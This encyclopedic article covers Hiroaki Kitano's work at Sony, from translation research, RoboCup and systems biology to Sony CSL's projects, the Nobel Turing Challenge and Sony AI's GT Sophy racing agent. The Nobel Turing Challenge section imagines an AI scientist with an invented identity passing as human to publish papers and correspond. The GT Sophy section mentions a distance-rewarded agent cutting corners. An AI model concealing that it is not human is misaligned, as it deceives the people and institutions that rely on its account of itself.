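# Hiroaki Kitano at Sony: Sony Computer Science Laboratories, Sony AI and the company's AI strategy

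## Kitano's research before he ran the laboratory, 1988 to 2010

Hiroaki Kitano, born in Tokyo in 1961, is a Japanese computer scientist and systems biologist who has worked for Sony since 1993. He runs Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), a small basic-research company that Sony founded in 1988. From 2022 to 2025 he was also chief technology officer of the Sony Group, the parent of Sony's games, music, film, electronics and image-sensor businesses. He trained in physics at International Christian University in Tokyo and then took a doctorate in computer science at Kyoto University, according to CIFAR's *Hiroaki Kitano*, a profile by a Canadian research institute that he advises. Before he took charge of the laboratory he worked on machine translation, robot football and the biology of cells, roughly in that order. His main posts are these:

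- 1988–1994: visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh
- 1993: joins Sony CSL as a researcher
- 1997: launches the robot football competition RoboCup, and becomes founding president of its federation
- 1998–2003: director of the Kitano Symbiotic Systems Project, a research programme with Japanese state funding
- 2009–2011: president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI)
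- since 2011: president and chief executive of Sony CSL
- from 2019: head of Sony AI, the company's dedicated AI research unit
- April 2022 – March 2025: chief technology officer of Sony Group
- since April 2025: Chief Technology Fellow of Sony Group

Biographies disagree about when Kitano stopped being chief technology officer. Milken Institute's *Hiroaki Kitano* gives 2024. Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano*, which lists his ranks by month, gives a later date and shows that he kept the job when he was promoted in April 2024. The shorter Milken biography probably mistakes the promotion for a departure.

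### The laboratory he joined

Sony CSL has its origins in NEWS, a workstation launched in January 1987 by Toshi Doi, an engineer who had helped to develop the compact disc player. NEWS quickly led the Japanese market, but Doi saw that it used Motorola processors and an operating system licensed from Berkeley, and contained nothing that Sony had invented. MIT Technology Review's *California Dreamin' Sony Style* (2000) reports that in April 1987 he asked his managers for a software laboratory that would work on networks and do long-term research. His model was Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where researchers with unusual freedom had produced the graphical user interface, the laser printer and Ethernet. He recruited Mario Tokoro, a professor at Keio University, to run the laboratory. Tokoro kept his university post and worked for Sony part-time until 1997.

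Sony CSL's *Corporate Data* confirms that Sony set the laboratory up in February 1988 as a separate company, Sony Computer Science Laboratories, Inc. It has always been small. Around 2000 it had 32 researchers, four of them in Paris, in a group of 170,000 employees. They worked on one-year contracts with an annual review, which was rare in Japan, but were otherwise free to choose their work. Kitano told MIT Technology Review that in five years Tokoro had never told him what to work on. Sony funded the laboratory and left it alone. Toriyama, Sawhney and Kruse, in a business-school case set in 2019, describe the same arrangement under Kitano, with the director free to hire, fire and fund researchers because the chief executive trusted him.

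Tokoro said that, even with this freedom, the laboratory existed to develop technologies that would create new markets for Sony. One such technology was Aperios, an operating system for audio and video devices that moved into the parent company in 1996 along with four or five of its developers. In Tokyo Updates' *Research for the Future of Humanity*, Kitano recalled that the laboratory had to concentrate on core computer science, such as distributed operating systems, in its first decade. His own interests were some distance from that work and from any product.

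### Translation from memory

At Carnegie Mellon, Kitano worked on speech-to-speech translation, in which a person speaks in English and a machine says the same thing in Japanese. The usual method at the time was to write grammar rules by hand, analyse the sentence with them, and build a sentence in the other language from the analysis. Kitano belonged to a school that wanted to store a very large number of past examples and translate each new sentence by finding the ones it resembled. *The IXM2 Parallel Associative Processor for AI*, an article on one of the machines he used, describes the philosophy behind this approach as "episodic memory as the foundation of intelligence".

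The mechanism is marker-passing, in which small tokens travel along the links of a network. Kitano (1992) describes his own system as one of several that use it. In an invented example, a traveller says "I want a room", and the memory already holds "I want a taxi" with its translation, *takushii ga hoshii*. The network has a node for each word, nodes for more general concepts above the words, and recorded sequences of concepts. The sequence *person, want, thing* is linked to the Japanese pattern *thing ga hoshii*.

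To translate "I want a room", the system starts with a prediction marker on the first element of every sequence in memory. The word "I" sends an activation marker up to the concept *person*, where it collides with the prediction markers of all the sequences that start with a person. Those prediction markers then move to the second element. "Want" advances only the sequences that have wanting in second place, and the others drop out. The article "a" has no effect. "Room" sends a marker up to *thing* and completes the sequence. The system then puts *heya*, the Japanese word for room, into the open slot of the Japanese pattern and produces *heya ga hoshii*, without needing a hand-written rule about asking for rooms.

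On an ordinary computer, this method gets slower as more examples are added to improve it, because a serial processor checks them one at a time. Oi, Sumita and Iida described the same problem in *Example-Based Machine Translation on a Massively Parallel Associative Processor, IXM2* (1993), for a related method that measures the distance between the input and every stored example. They used associative memory, hardware in which all the cells compare their contents with the query at once. The search ran about 12 times faster than on a standard workstation of the day, fast enough that they expected real-time translation over the telephone.

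Kitano had been running his own system on the same machine for some years. In *Massively parallel spoken language processing using a parallel associative processor IXM2*, Kitano, Higuchi and Tomita (1990) recognised the syntax of spoken input in a few milliseconds. A year later, in *Massively Parallel Memory-Based Parsing*, Kitano and Higuchi (1991) ran a few thousand operations in parallel, and parsing time grew only in proportion to sentence length. Kitano also moved the approach to a second machine, the Semantic Network Array Processor (Kitano, Moldovan and Cha, 1991, *Toward High Performance Machine Translation*). The millisecond figures cover only parsing, which is one step in translating speech. They do not measure the quality of the Japanese output or how well the system handled recognition errors.

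In 1993 Kitano won the Computers and Thought Award, which IJCAI gives to outstanding young researchers in AI. According to Sony CSL's biography, he won it for building large-scale, data-driven AI systems on massively parallel computers. In his prize lecture, he spoke on the "Challenges of Massive Parallelism" (Kitano, 1993, *Computers and Thought Award*). Most AI researchers at the time were still trying to write better rules, while Kitano had working systems that relied heavily on stored data and computing power.

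That same year, Kitano argued that researchers had learned to handle parallel hardware and should now commit to "grand challenge" applications with real social, economic and scientific impact. He thought massive computing, massive data and proper modelling would make these possible, and he cited the chess machine Deep Thought as evidence of the power of computing.

### RoboCup as a research design

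Kitano ended up organising a grand challenge in football, RoboCup. Its stated goal is that by 2050 a team of autonomous humanoid robots will beat the reigning World Cup champions. In an interview for RoboCup (2017), Kitano explained that he chose football by asking himself where society would need robots and AI in 20 or 30 years, listing the technologies this would take, and looking for a single task that used all of them and that anybody could follow.

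Chess failed that test, though it had been AI researchers' favourite problem for decades and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in May 1997. In *RoboCup: A Challenge Problem for AI* (1997), Kitano, Asada, Kuniyoshi and colleagues compared chess with robot football feature by feature. In chess, the position doesn't change while a player thinks, the players take turns and both see the whole board, the input is symbolic, and one program moves all the pieces. In football, the situation changes constantly. Each robot has to act in real time on a partial view from a noisy camera, and a team is made up of several separate controllers that have to cooperate. Driving a car or searching a collapsed building is much more like football than chess.

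A goal fifty years away is too distant to guide a graduate student's immediate work, so RoboCup splits the problem into leagues. Small wheeled robots play a fast game that rewards coordination, while larger ones in the middle-size league carry their own sensors. In the four-legged league every team used the same robot, Sony's AIBO, so teams had to win through better software. The universities in that league then published their code, which let the next year's teams build on the winners' work. *Entertainment Robot AIBO*, by Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues, credits this sharing with rapid progress in walking, vision and teamwork. Other leagues applied the same technology to disaster rescue and later to household tasks, and a junior competition brought in schoolchildren.

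The first RoboCup tournament, in Nagoya in 1997, filled about a third of a 1,250-square-metre hall. When television crews asked Kitano when the match would begin, he told them it had started five minutes earlier. Twenty years later, he was pleased that cameras that used to fail under indoor lighting now worked in sunlight, but disappointed that humanoid robots had improved more slowly than he expected and still couldn't run about freely or jump. He took more satisfaction in what had come out of the competition. A participant in the small-size league later founded the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million, and a member of a French team co-founded the robot maker Aldebaran.

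These are the founder's own examples, and it is hard to know how many of those people would have built robots anyway. But RoboCup clearly succeeded in getting scattered laboratories to work on a shared problem and compare results every year.

### How much of AIBO was his

From 1994, Koji Kageyama led the development of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony put on sale in 1999. His talk *Entertainment Robot AIBOの開発* (Kageyama, 2002) traces the project to a handful of colleagues in a Sony research laboratory who were looking for their next subject at the end of 1993. They wanted an autonomous robot that could work in the real world, and entertainment seemed to be the only market where customers would tolerate its mistakes. Short biographies of Kitano differ from this account. They often credit him with AIBO, and some say he started the project.

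Their first prototype took two weeks to build. It had six legs, whiskers and an 8-bit controller, and everyone agreed that it resembled an insect. They then spent about two and a half years working on a four-legged version. Kageyama does not mention Kitano in his account, and says that hardly anybody in the company believed in the idea during that time.

The entry on AIBO by Fujita and colleagues in the Robotics Society of Japan's history of the field credits five developers: Masahiro Fujita, Kageyama, Tadashi Otsuki, Satoshi Amagai and Doi. Kitano appears only in its list of related papers, as a co-author of three. MIT Technology Review likewise attributes the robot to a different laboratory, Doi's Digital Creatures, and credits Sony CSL with the Aperios operating system. Sony CSL's current biography of Kitano does not mention AIBO, though an employer would have good reason to include it.

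Research papers show that Kitano contributed to AIBO's development. He and Fujita wrote the 1998 journal article on the four-legged prototype, and with Kageyama they wrote two more on robots with interchangeable parts. Fujita and Kageyama alone wrote the first paper on AIBO's open architecture, in 1997. Kitano is first author only on work about football. *Sony legged robot for RoboCup challenge* (Kitano, Fujita and colleagues, 1998) presents the machine as both a pet and a player. Both men also appear in early patent filings from 1997, listed in the blog post *Sony AIBO* (2015), with Fujita as sole inventor of the basic robot system and Kitano as the last of five inventors on an "electronic pet system".

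Kitano collaborated on the robot at the research stage and found a second use for it in university laboratories. Nothing in these records shows that he originated it or led its development.

Part of the confusion may come from Kitano's own humanoid robot, PINO. The state-funded Kitano Symbiotic Systems Project built it from cheap off-the-shelf parts, with an open design, and it was about 70 centimetres tall. *Stories of QRIO and PINO, and Beyond*, by Fujita, Kawanami and colleagues, distinguishes it from QRIO, the humanoid that Sony developed after AIBO. PINO went to the Venice Biennale in 2000 and to the Museum of Modern Art in New York in 2001, according to the project's *PINO* page.

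### From robots to cells

The same project was also simulating fruit flies. JST's list of its papers, *北野共生システムプロジェクト* (2002), includes both RoboCup articles and a model of how genes interact to form a fly's leg. Kitano was already writing about biology in the mid-1990s. A list of his publications that Sony CSL kept in that decade includes work on the evolution of metabolism in 1994 and on how cells differentiate in 1995, while he was still publishing on learning machines. By 1998 Sony CSL listed systems biology among its key research themes, with his name beside it.

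He set out the programme in *Systems biology: a brief overview*, a 2002 article in *Science*. He wrote that a catalogue of genes and proteins is like a list of an aeroplane's parts, which is useful but does not explain how the aeroplane flies. Biologists would need to know the structure of the system (which parts act on which), its dynamics (how it behaves over time), its methods of control, and the principles for redesigning it. That requires combining measurement with computer modelling, and it also requires common tools. In 2003 Kitano and many others published the Systems Biology Markup Language, a file format that lets one program read a model built in another.

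He promoted robustness more than any other idea, defining it in *Biological robustness* (2004) as a system's ability to maintain its functions despite internal or external disturbances. He found that organisms and engineered systems achieve it by the same means: feedback control, back-up routes to the same result, modules that contain damage, and buffers that keep low-level noise from affecting high-level function. His engineering example is an airliner's automatic flight control, which corrects for gusts and uses several computers of different design so that a single fault won't disable them all.

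However, a system that has adapted to be robust against the disturbances it usually meets tends to be fragile against unusual ones. An airliner can withstand turbulence but depends on electrical power, which a primitive glider doesn't need. Kitano took this trade-off from the control theorist John Doyle and his co-workers and applied it to medicine, with diabetes as one of his main examples. In his account, human metabolism evolved to cope with hunger, hard physical work and infection, so it is good at keeping sugar available in the blood. When people have plenty of food and get little exercise, the same mechanisms keep blood sugar too high.

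In a later paper, *Towards a theory of biological robustness* (2007), he wrote the idea down as a formula:

R = ∫ ψ(p) D(p) dp

Here p is a disturbance, ψ(p) is the probability that it occurs, and D(p) is the share of normal function the system keeps when it does, with zero meaning failure. R is therefore the system's average performance over all possible disturbances. In a made-up example for diabetes, a body keeps all of its function under hunger and half of it under overeating. If hunger makes up 90% of the disturbances, R is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If overeating makes up 90% instead, R falls to 0.55, although the body has not changed. Calling an organism robust therefore means little without specifying the function and the disturbances.

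Sydney Brenner, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the nematode worm, argued in *Sequences and consequences* (2010) that systems biologists were trying to solve an impossible inverse problem. He said they could not work backwards from the behaviour of a complex system to the model that produces it, because too many different models fit the same data.

Kitano's 2002 article already contains a partial reply to Brenner's objection. He describes a loop in which researchers build a model on a hypothesis, simulate it, and test its predictions in the laboratory, where they can delete a gene or block a protein. Each intervention rules out some models that observation alone could not. This seems right for small circuits with a known list of parts, so Brenner's objection looks fairly weak there. It looks strong against modelling an entire human cell, which would require an enormous number of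 experiments. Robustness adds to the difficulty, because a robust system behaves much the same under many different internal settings.

By 2010, Kitano had a habit of publicly announcing a distant goal and letting other people compete to reach it. He had called for grand challenges in 1993 and launched one four years later, and he would go on to propose the Nobel Turing Challenge, to build an AI system that makes major scientific discoveries. This habit seems to be his own. He had also come to treat problems as whole systems, whether the parts were players on a pitch or proteins in a cell. Tokoro shared this approach, and in 2008 he introduced the term "open systems science" at the laboratory for research on systems that nobody can isolate or rerun.

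## President of Sony CSL: research priorities since 2011

When Kitano became president in 2011, he inherited the idea of open systems science, which Tokoro had proposed three years earlier. He has used it since then to explain why a computer science laboratory should work on farming, power grids and the future of science.

### Open systems science

Open systems science starts from the claim that some of the most important problems can't be studied through ordinary experiments, which need a closed system. In such an experiment, the researcher isolates a piece of the world, changes one thing, observes the result and repeats the test. The climate can't be isolated this way because it depends on farming, farming depends on markets, and markets depend on government policy, so there is no obvious place to draw the boundary. Its history also happens only once, so nobody can rerun the twentieth century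 with half the emissions.

In Sony CSL's *Message from the Director*, dated February 2022, Kitano writes that "we" proposed the idea in 2008, for the laboratory's twentieth anniversary. The term was Tokoro's, but Kitano draws practical conclusions from it. He writes that researchers should combine knowledge from many fields and work outside the laboratory, and that they may have to keep studying a system while helping to change it. He adds that empirical science must work with art, in the old sense of the Latin *ars*.

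It is doubtful that this amounts to a method, because a method should help two researchers who disagree find out which of them is right. Suppose a farmer plants in a new way and harvests more. The cause may be the new planting, a wet year, or help from visiting scientists. Kitano's statement of open systems science has no rule for telling these apart. Other fields whose subjects are unrepeatable do have such rules. Epidemiologists compare similar populations, and climate scientists simulate the same century with and without the emissions. Open systems science is mainly a statement of aims, with one working rule that researchers stay involved while the system changes. The rule probably helps to get things built, but it makes the evidence harder to trust because the people who want the change also measure it.

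### Running a laboratory of forty people

Kitano runs the laboratory much as Tokoro did. In his 2021 talk for Tokyo Updates, he described 30 to 40 researchers, each with their own agenda. He looks for what he calls "crazy people", who already know what they want to do. He lets them choose their subjects because they are "much more knowledgeable than I", so he sets priorities mostly by deciding whom to hire.

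Kitano divides the laboratory's history into decades. The first focused on core computer science, and the second on biomedicine, brain science and economics. In the third, energy, climate, health and biodiversity took up a large share of the research. That decade began in 2008, so the turn towards global problems may have started before he became president in 2011. The laboratory also provides data analysis and training to the whole Sony Group.

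Sony CSL's motto is "Act Beyond Borders", referring to the borders between disciplines, between countries, and between research and business. Most laboratories hand their results to somebody else to put into use. Kitano argues that researchers should do the deployment themselves, because in a complicated setting nobody can guarantee that a result will survive the handover. Some results go into Sony's businesses, and others are put to use through outside companies, utilities or government agencies. Sometimes the laboratory commercialises them directly.

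Kitano also wants the laboratory to stay small. He writes that it should free individuals to do as much as they can and spread its influence by winning over like-minded people elsewhere, an approach he calls "Global Influence Projection". The weakness is that a project with one committed founder depends heavily on that person.

In February 2022 the laboratory changed its mission from "Research for the Future of Humanity" to "Research for the Future of Humanity and Our Planet". Sony CSL said the aim was to bring human civilisation into harmony with the sustainability of the planet. In March it held a three-day open house, the first that the general public could attend, and devoted one day to sustainability. It has also set up a Planetary Navigation Group, led by Masatoshi Funabashi, to work on sustainability problems.

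With the new wording, Kitano mostly gave official recognition to work his researchers had already chosen. Funabashi had tested his farming system in Africa, and the energy project had run for five years on Okinawa, before the mission changed.

### Farming with two hundred species

Funabashi's farming system, Synecoculture, is the clearest case of open systems science in practice. An industrial farm grows one crop, which yields well but wears out the soil and drives out other species. Funabashi plants 100 to 200 kinds of crops and other plants together on one plot and tries to create a working ecosystem, including insects that eat the plants and predators that eat the insects. He aims for more biodiversity than the land would have if people left it alone.

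Deciding what to plant is difficult. Kitano estimates that a conventional farmer makes four or five major decisions about a crop, such as when to sow, fertilise and harvest. With a hundred species on one plot, no farmer can keep track of every combination. The laboratory therefore built a large database of which plants suit which terrain and which other species, and combines it with sensors to advise the farmer.

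The main trial was in Burkina Faso, on land that had almost turned to desert. Kitano said that after three years the land was fertile and highly diverse, and that 500 square metres earned one person the equivalent of 1,000 euros a month. A family of three with 1,500 square metres would make 3,000 euros a month, which he compared with average incomes in Southeast Asia.

That figure comes to 240,000 euros per hectare per year, while a hectare of European wheat brings in perhaps one or two thousand. Fresh vegetables sell for far more than grain, so a small plot near a good market could do very well. But Kitano didn't say how much labour the plot needed or what neighbouring farms earned in the same years, and prices would fall if many farmers sold the same produce. The trial is good evidence that the method can restore poor land, but much weaker evidence that thousands of families could make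 a living from it.

Funabashi started the work and leads the company that the laboratory founded to spread it. A research and training centre also serves the region. His recent research has moved towards cities. Sony CSL's *News&Articles* lists a November 2026 paper in which he and his colleagues used drones to measure how well such planted ecosystems cool their surroundings in extreme heat.

### Sharing batteries on Okinawa

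The energy project began in 2010, when the laboratory used renewable power to run public screenings of the football World Cup in Ghana, with support from JICA, Japan's development agency. It then brought the system back to Japan and ran it in Okinawa for five years.

Each house has solar panels and a lithium-ion battery, and a private power line connects the batteries. On a sunny day many of the batteries are full by late morning, and any further power from the panels would otherwise go to waste. If one household is out at work with a full battery while a neighbour is at home running the air conditioning on a half-empty one, the system automatically sends the first house's surplus to the second. Each household can manage with a smaller battery because it can also use its neighbours' batteries.

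Kitano estimated that a house needs a battery of about 50 kilowatt-hours to cover 96% of its electricity on its own, but only 20 with the exchange. That is 60% less of an expensive component. The saving comes from differences in how households use power, so it should be largest where their routines vary. The exchange helps little during a week of cloud, when all the neighbouring houses are short of sunlight.

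The laboratory could have tried to build a business on the technology, but Kitano said the first pandemic lockdowns changed his mind. He noted that carbon emissions fell only to about the level of ten years earlier, even with much of the world economy at a standstill, and concluded that one company would be too slow. The laboratory released the system, which real households had used, as open-source software through the Hyphae project at the Linux Foundation's energy branch. Kitano did not name the person who started the project. Daisuke Kawamoto and Kotaro Jinushi presented it at the 2022 open house.

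### Extending the body

Jun Rekimoto's research on human augmentation, which uses technology to extend what people can perceive and do, began in the laboratory's first decade, long before Kitano was in charge. Kitano calls him the father of augmented reality, the overlaying of computer images on the real world. Rekimoto was a pioneer of the field, but the title is generous, because Ivan Sutherland had built a see-through headset by 1968. Rekimoto became the first director of the Kyoto laboratory in 2020 and is now a senior fellow.

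Ken Endo turned a related idea into products that people use. He was building a two-legged robot with Kitano when a close friend lost a leg, and he realised that nothing he knew about walking robots could help. He moved to the MIT Media Lab to work on prosthetics and later founded Xiborg, a company that makes running blades. Endo simulates how an athlete's body and the blade move together. He found that runners with blades need quite different training from other sprinters because the mechanics are so different. A member of Japan's bronze-winning Paralympic relay team ran on one of his blades. Endo also works with a clinic in India on cheap artificial legs.

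His larger goal is for a Paralympic sprinter to run faster than the Olympic champion, which he thinks would change how people see disability. His session at the 2022 open house was still about how an athlete with a prosthesis could run 100 metres in under ten seconds.

Shinichi Furuya gave up a career as a concert pianist after an injury, and then developed a device that records a top player's finger movements and lets a student feel them. Young pianists train with it at an academy that the laboratory runs. Kitano contributed by hiring or keeping these researchers and giving them freedom, but their ideas came from their own lives.

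Flow Machines, which came out of the Paris laboratory, first became known for generating a song in the style of the Beatles. Composers had no use for that because they wanted to write in their own style, so the team rebuilt it as a plug-in for music software. The plug-in learns a composer's own phrases and offers several ways to continue. Sony Music in Japan has run a channel of background music made with it.

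### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano's own main research proposal from these years is to automate science. He argued for it in a 2016 article that focused on the limits of human cognition, then developed it fully in a later paper. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) called for AI systems that can do research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. The prize symbolizes the level he has in mind. A single lucky discovery would not count, because he wants a steady flow of them.

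Kitano sets two goals. The first is a highly autonomous system that does research at scale. The second is a system that also chooses its own topics strategically and can explain in publications why a discovery matters and the reasoning behind it.

The proposal's central idea is that the machine should generate and test as many hypotheses as possible without first judging their value, whereas human scientists pursue those that look important. Kitano expects some of the machine's hypotheses to turn out to matter. His reason for this approach is what he calls the horizon problem. A great discovery may depend on a series of dull ones, and a search that scores every step by its likely importance will stop before reaching it.

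In biology, he would begin with hypotheses about molecules, because most explanations in the field end there. Suppose a compound slows the growth of a cell. It might block a single enzyme, or damage the cell's membrane and also starve it of sugar. The system splits each explanation into smaller claims until it reaches ones that a robot can test, then uses the results to decide which explanation to keep. It does this for whole sets of hypotheses at once.

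The published literature is full of errors and contradictions, so Kitano would have the system split its record of what is true into two internally consistent versions when two findings conflict. Later experiments may eliminate one version, or show that both hold under different conditions, in which case they merge again.

Whether such a system could pass for a human scientist is a separate question, for which Kitano refers to the Feigenbaum Test, a version of the Turing Test in which the machine must be indistinguishable from an expert in a particular field. He imagines an AI with an invented identity that publishes papers and answers letters, and mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, whom nobody is known to have met. He thinks the challenge will be practically complete when the Nobel committee has to worry about whether a candidate is human. He leaves open whether a successful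 system would resemble a human scientist at all. It seems right to separate imitation from discovery, since a machine could write like a professor without discovering anything.

Kitano raises the objection that this approach is brute force, too inefficient to find anything significant, and that the real skill in science is asking the right question. He answers that early AI researchers were sure brute force would fail at chess and that programs needed human-style rules of thumb. Deep Blue then won at chess and AlphaGo won at Go, through massive computing and machine learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, later beat the version that had studied them.

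Kitano admits that science differs from Go in three ways. In science, the space of hypotheses may be infinite, the records are often wrong, and testing an idea usually takes a slow, costly experiment. He thinks all three problems are manageable.

The last of these is a bigger problem than he allows. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes roughly 200 million pairs. A laboratory that ran a million experiments a day could test every pair in under seven months, but testing every group of three would take more than 3,600 years. The machine therefore has to test only some combinations, and Kitano does call sampling one of the most important areas of research. But AlphaGo, too, won by learning which moves deserved attention and ignoring nearly all the others. Its success supports machines that learn good judgement at least as well as it supports exhaustive search.

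### How close AI had come by late 2026

Ross King, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), judges that progress towards the 2050 goal is ahead of schedule. He is not a neutral judge, because he built Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, and he helps to organise the Challenge. But events since his paper appeared in August support him. In November 2026 researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation open since the 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month.

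Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but these results are easily as difficult as the work Kitano had in mind. They also fit his list of differences between science and games, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, whereas testing a claim about a cell requires a laboratory.

In the experimental sciences, AI has mostly sped up work that people direct. In Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, one chemist said that three rounds of AI-guided experiments had given his laboratory the kind of progress in two weeks that would once have taken ten years. King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system runs and interprets its own experiments on a question people have set, and several robotic laboratories work at roughly this level. Kitano's second goal is closer to level 5, where the system decides for itself which problems are important. King finds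 that no existing system matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

Some of the objections from a year earlier are now outdated. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, from October 2025, cites a test of 57 AI agents that could complete about 70% of individual research tasks but only 1% of whole projects. Models have improved so much since then that this figure no longer means much. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, worried that AI would struggle to pose fresh and creative questions without experience of the world. The November proofs don't settle this, because human mathematicians had posed both problems long before. AI now looks likely to make a Nobel-level discovery well before 2050, but it is much less certain that it will also have chosen the question.

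Kitano can take credit for naming the goal early, though probably not for much of the progress. None of the systems that King singles out in his survey came from Sony CSL. The Challenge also lacks the annual matches that made RoboCup work by showing each team where it stood. It has operated largely through meetings. *Bridging Excellence in AI Science*, from The Systems Biology Institute, describes one of these, an India–Japan workshop in 2025, and lists Kitano as the institute's chairman. That year participants were still discussing how to pay for a prize.

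### The laboratory in 2026

Sony CSL has laboratories in Tokyo, Kyoto, Paris and Rome. The Kyoto laboratory studies what makes life feel rich, partly by working with the city's tea masters and craftspeople. The Paris laboratory works on music, language, sustainability and how arguments spread online. The Rome laboratory is the newest and opened in 2022 under the physicist Vittorio Loreto. It has an agreement with the metropolitan government to study the city. According to Sony CSL (2025), Kitano went to the Osaka Expo in May 2025 to explain why the company had invested in Rome. Funabashi's planetary research belongs to a separate group, Transboundary Research, which deliberately has no home region.

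The laboratory's most ambitious current theme is the integration of humans with computers. Its researchers ask what remains of a person's identity and abilities when a machine supplies part of the thinking. Shunichi Kasahara has studied the sense of self in people whose bodies or perceptions are linked to computers. In 2026 he and his colleagues presented a museum project in which a scientist explains research to visitors alongside their own AI clones and learns from how the clones do it. In an October interview, he discussed whether something a person can do only with AI counts as that person's own ability.

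Kitano has also turned his attention to silk through the Kyoto Silk Hub, an attempt to rebuild an entirely Japanese silk supply chain using AI and robotics, from rearing silkworms to making the finished product. Sony CSL's *北野 宏明 代表取締役社長のインタビューが Forbes JAPAN に掲載されました* (2026) credits the launch to Hosoo Collective, a company run by Masataka Hosoo, the twelfth head of a Kyoto weaving house. Kitano appears there in conversation with Hosoo, and the project should not be attributed to him.

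The work probably attracts Kitano because breed, feed, climate and spinning all affect silk thread, which gives a machine many combinations to search through. HOSOO's *Reviving Silkworms* recounts that weavers of the Edo period, which ended in 1868, paid close attention to where their silk came from and even to which mulberry leaves the worms had eaten. A national research organisation keeps the genes of more than 1,000 kinds of silkworm.

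On 28 October 2026 Forbes JAPAN published the first part of Kitano's series "The Discovery Engine", whose title echoes the subtitle of his 2021 paper. In this first part, he and Hosoo discuss why modern silk still can't match the silk of 200 years ago.

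## Sony AI and its flagship projects since 2019

By 2018 Kitano was speaking for Sony on AI as well as running the laboratory. That September, Sony issued AI ethics guidelines for all executives and employees who use the technology. An outline by Sony's AI Collaboration Office, which promoted AI across the group, has seven headings: better lives and a better society, dialogue with stakeholders, products people can trust, privacy, fairness, transparency, and the development of AI and of people who can work on it.

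The headings in Sony's AI guidelines are so broad that they rule out very little. The guidelines name no forbidden uses, whereas Google's, published in June 2018, ruled out weapons. However, Kitano said Sony had long kept out of arms development, according to a news report of the time, *Sony sets out AI ethical guidelines*.

Sony introduced practical procedures later. According to a timeline by its AI Ethics Office, the company set up a committee in 2019 to review uses of AI in advance, and added an ethics assessment to its quality-management system for electronics in 2021. The assessment probably matters more than the guidelines, because engineers can forget a principle they agree with but have to pass a quality check.

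Kitano also became the executive in charge of AI Collaboration, a title Sony AI used for him in a 2021 news item. Masahiro Fujita, one of the developers of AIBO, worked in the office that carried out this role and was also a director of Sony AI, according to the title slide of his *Sony Group AI Ethics Activity*.

### A second research organisation

Sony announced Sony AI on 19 November 2019, with Kitano as its global head and offices in Japan, Europe and the United States (Sony, 2019). Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, headed the American office. He was president of the RoboCup Federation, which Kitano had founded, and in 2007 had won the Computers and Thought Award, which Kitano had also won. Like Tokoro at Sony CSL, Stone kept his university post. The unit became a company in April 2020.

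The different purposes of Sony AI and Sony CSL suggest why Sony created a new unit, though it did not explain this in the announcement. Sony CSL lets its forty researchers choose their own subjects, so a business that needs better image sensors can't count on any of them wanting to work on that. For Sony AI, the company chose the subjects first and then recruited people to work on them. It wanted the unit to transform its existing businesses, help create new ones, and work closely with the business units that would use the results.

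This also required larger teams. In the week of the announcement, Carlson reported in the newspaper article *UT professor to lead new Sony AI division* that Stone expected about 13 researchers in the American group alone. The unit's first big paper had 27 authors in New York, Tokyo and Zürich, nearly as many people as the whole research staff of Sony CSL.

Sony AI began with three flagship projects, its name for large research programmes tied to one field of application:

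- **Gaming.** Researchers already used games to compare AI systems, and Sony expected new kinds of play from the work.
- **Imaging and sensing.** Sony thought AI would be critical to the value of its sensor business in the coming years.
- **Gastronomy.** Sony had no food business. It regarded chefs as creators, like musicians and film-makers, and wanted to give them new tools.

AI ethics started as a smaller exploratory project.

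### Teaching a program to race

The gaming project produced Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a program that drives in Gran Turismo, a PlayStation racing game with very realistic physics. Polyphony Digital, a Sony subsidiary, makes the game. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they built GT Sophy.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries an action and receives a numerical reward for how well it went. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more total reward, without anyone showing it the right action.

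Ten times a second, GT Sophy received exact figures for its own speed, rotation and acceleration, the load and slip of each tyre, and the position and movement of nearby cars, including those behind it. A map gave it the road ahead as 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line, spaced to cover roughly the next six seconds of driving. It output two numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. Unlike human players, it couldn't change gear or adjust the traction control.

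The agent consists mainly of two neural networks. The policy chooses the action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. Each tenth of a second of delay multiplies the weight of a future reward by 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The critic predicts a spread of possible outcomes, whereas a simpler design would predict only the average. In a hypothetical case, braking very late for a corner might gain a tenth of a second nine times out of ten and cause a crash the other time, a risk the average would hide. Without predicting the spread, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap on the Lago Maggiore track.

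The team trained it on 10 to 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 cars at once. It could get round a track after a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference dataset. It took at least nine more days, and over 45,000 hours of driving in total, to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times.

### Rewards for speed and for manners

GT Sophy's basic reward was the distance the car had covered along the centre line since the last observation. An agent rewarded only for distance will cut corners, so GT Sophy earned nothing while off the track and also received a penalty. On two of the three tracks, the penalty was the time off course multiplied by the square of the speed, so a mistake at 200 km/h was penalised four times as heavily as the same mistake at 100 km/h. GT Sophy lost reward in a similar way for hitting a wall.

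This taught the agent to drive fast but not to race. It could sit behind a quick opponent and collect plenty of reward without risking a crash. Wurman and his team therefore added a passing reward for each nearby opponent, from 20 metres behind to 40 metres in front:

R = d − d′

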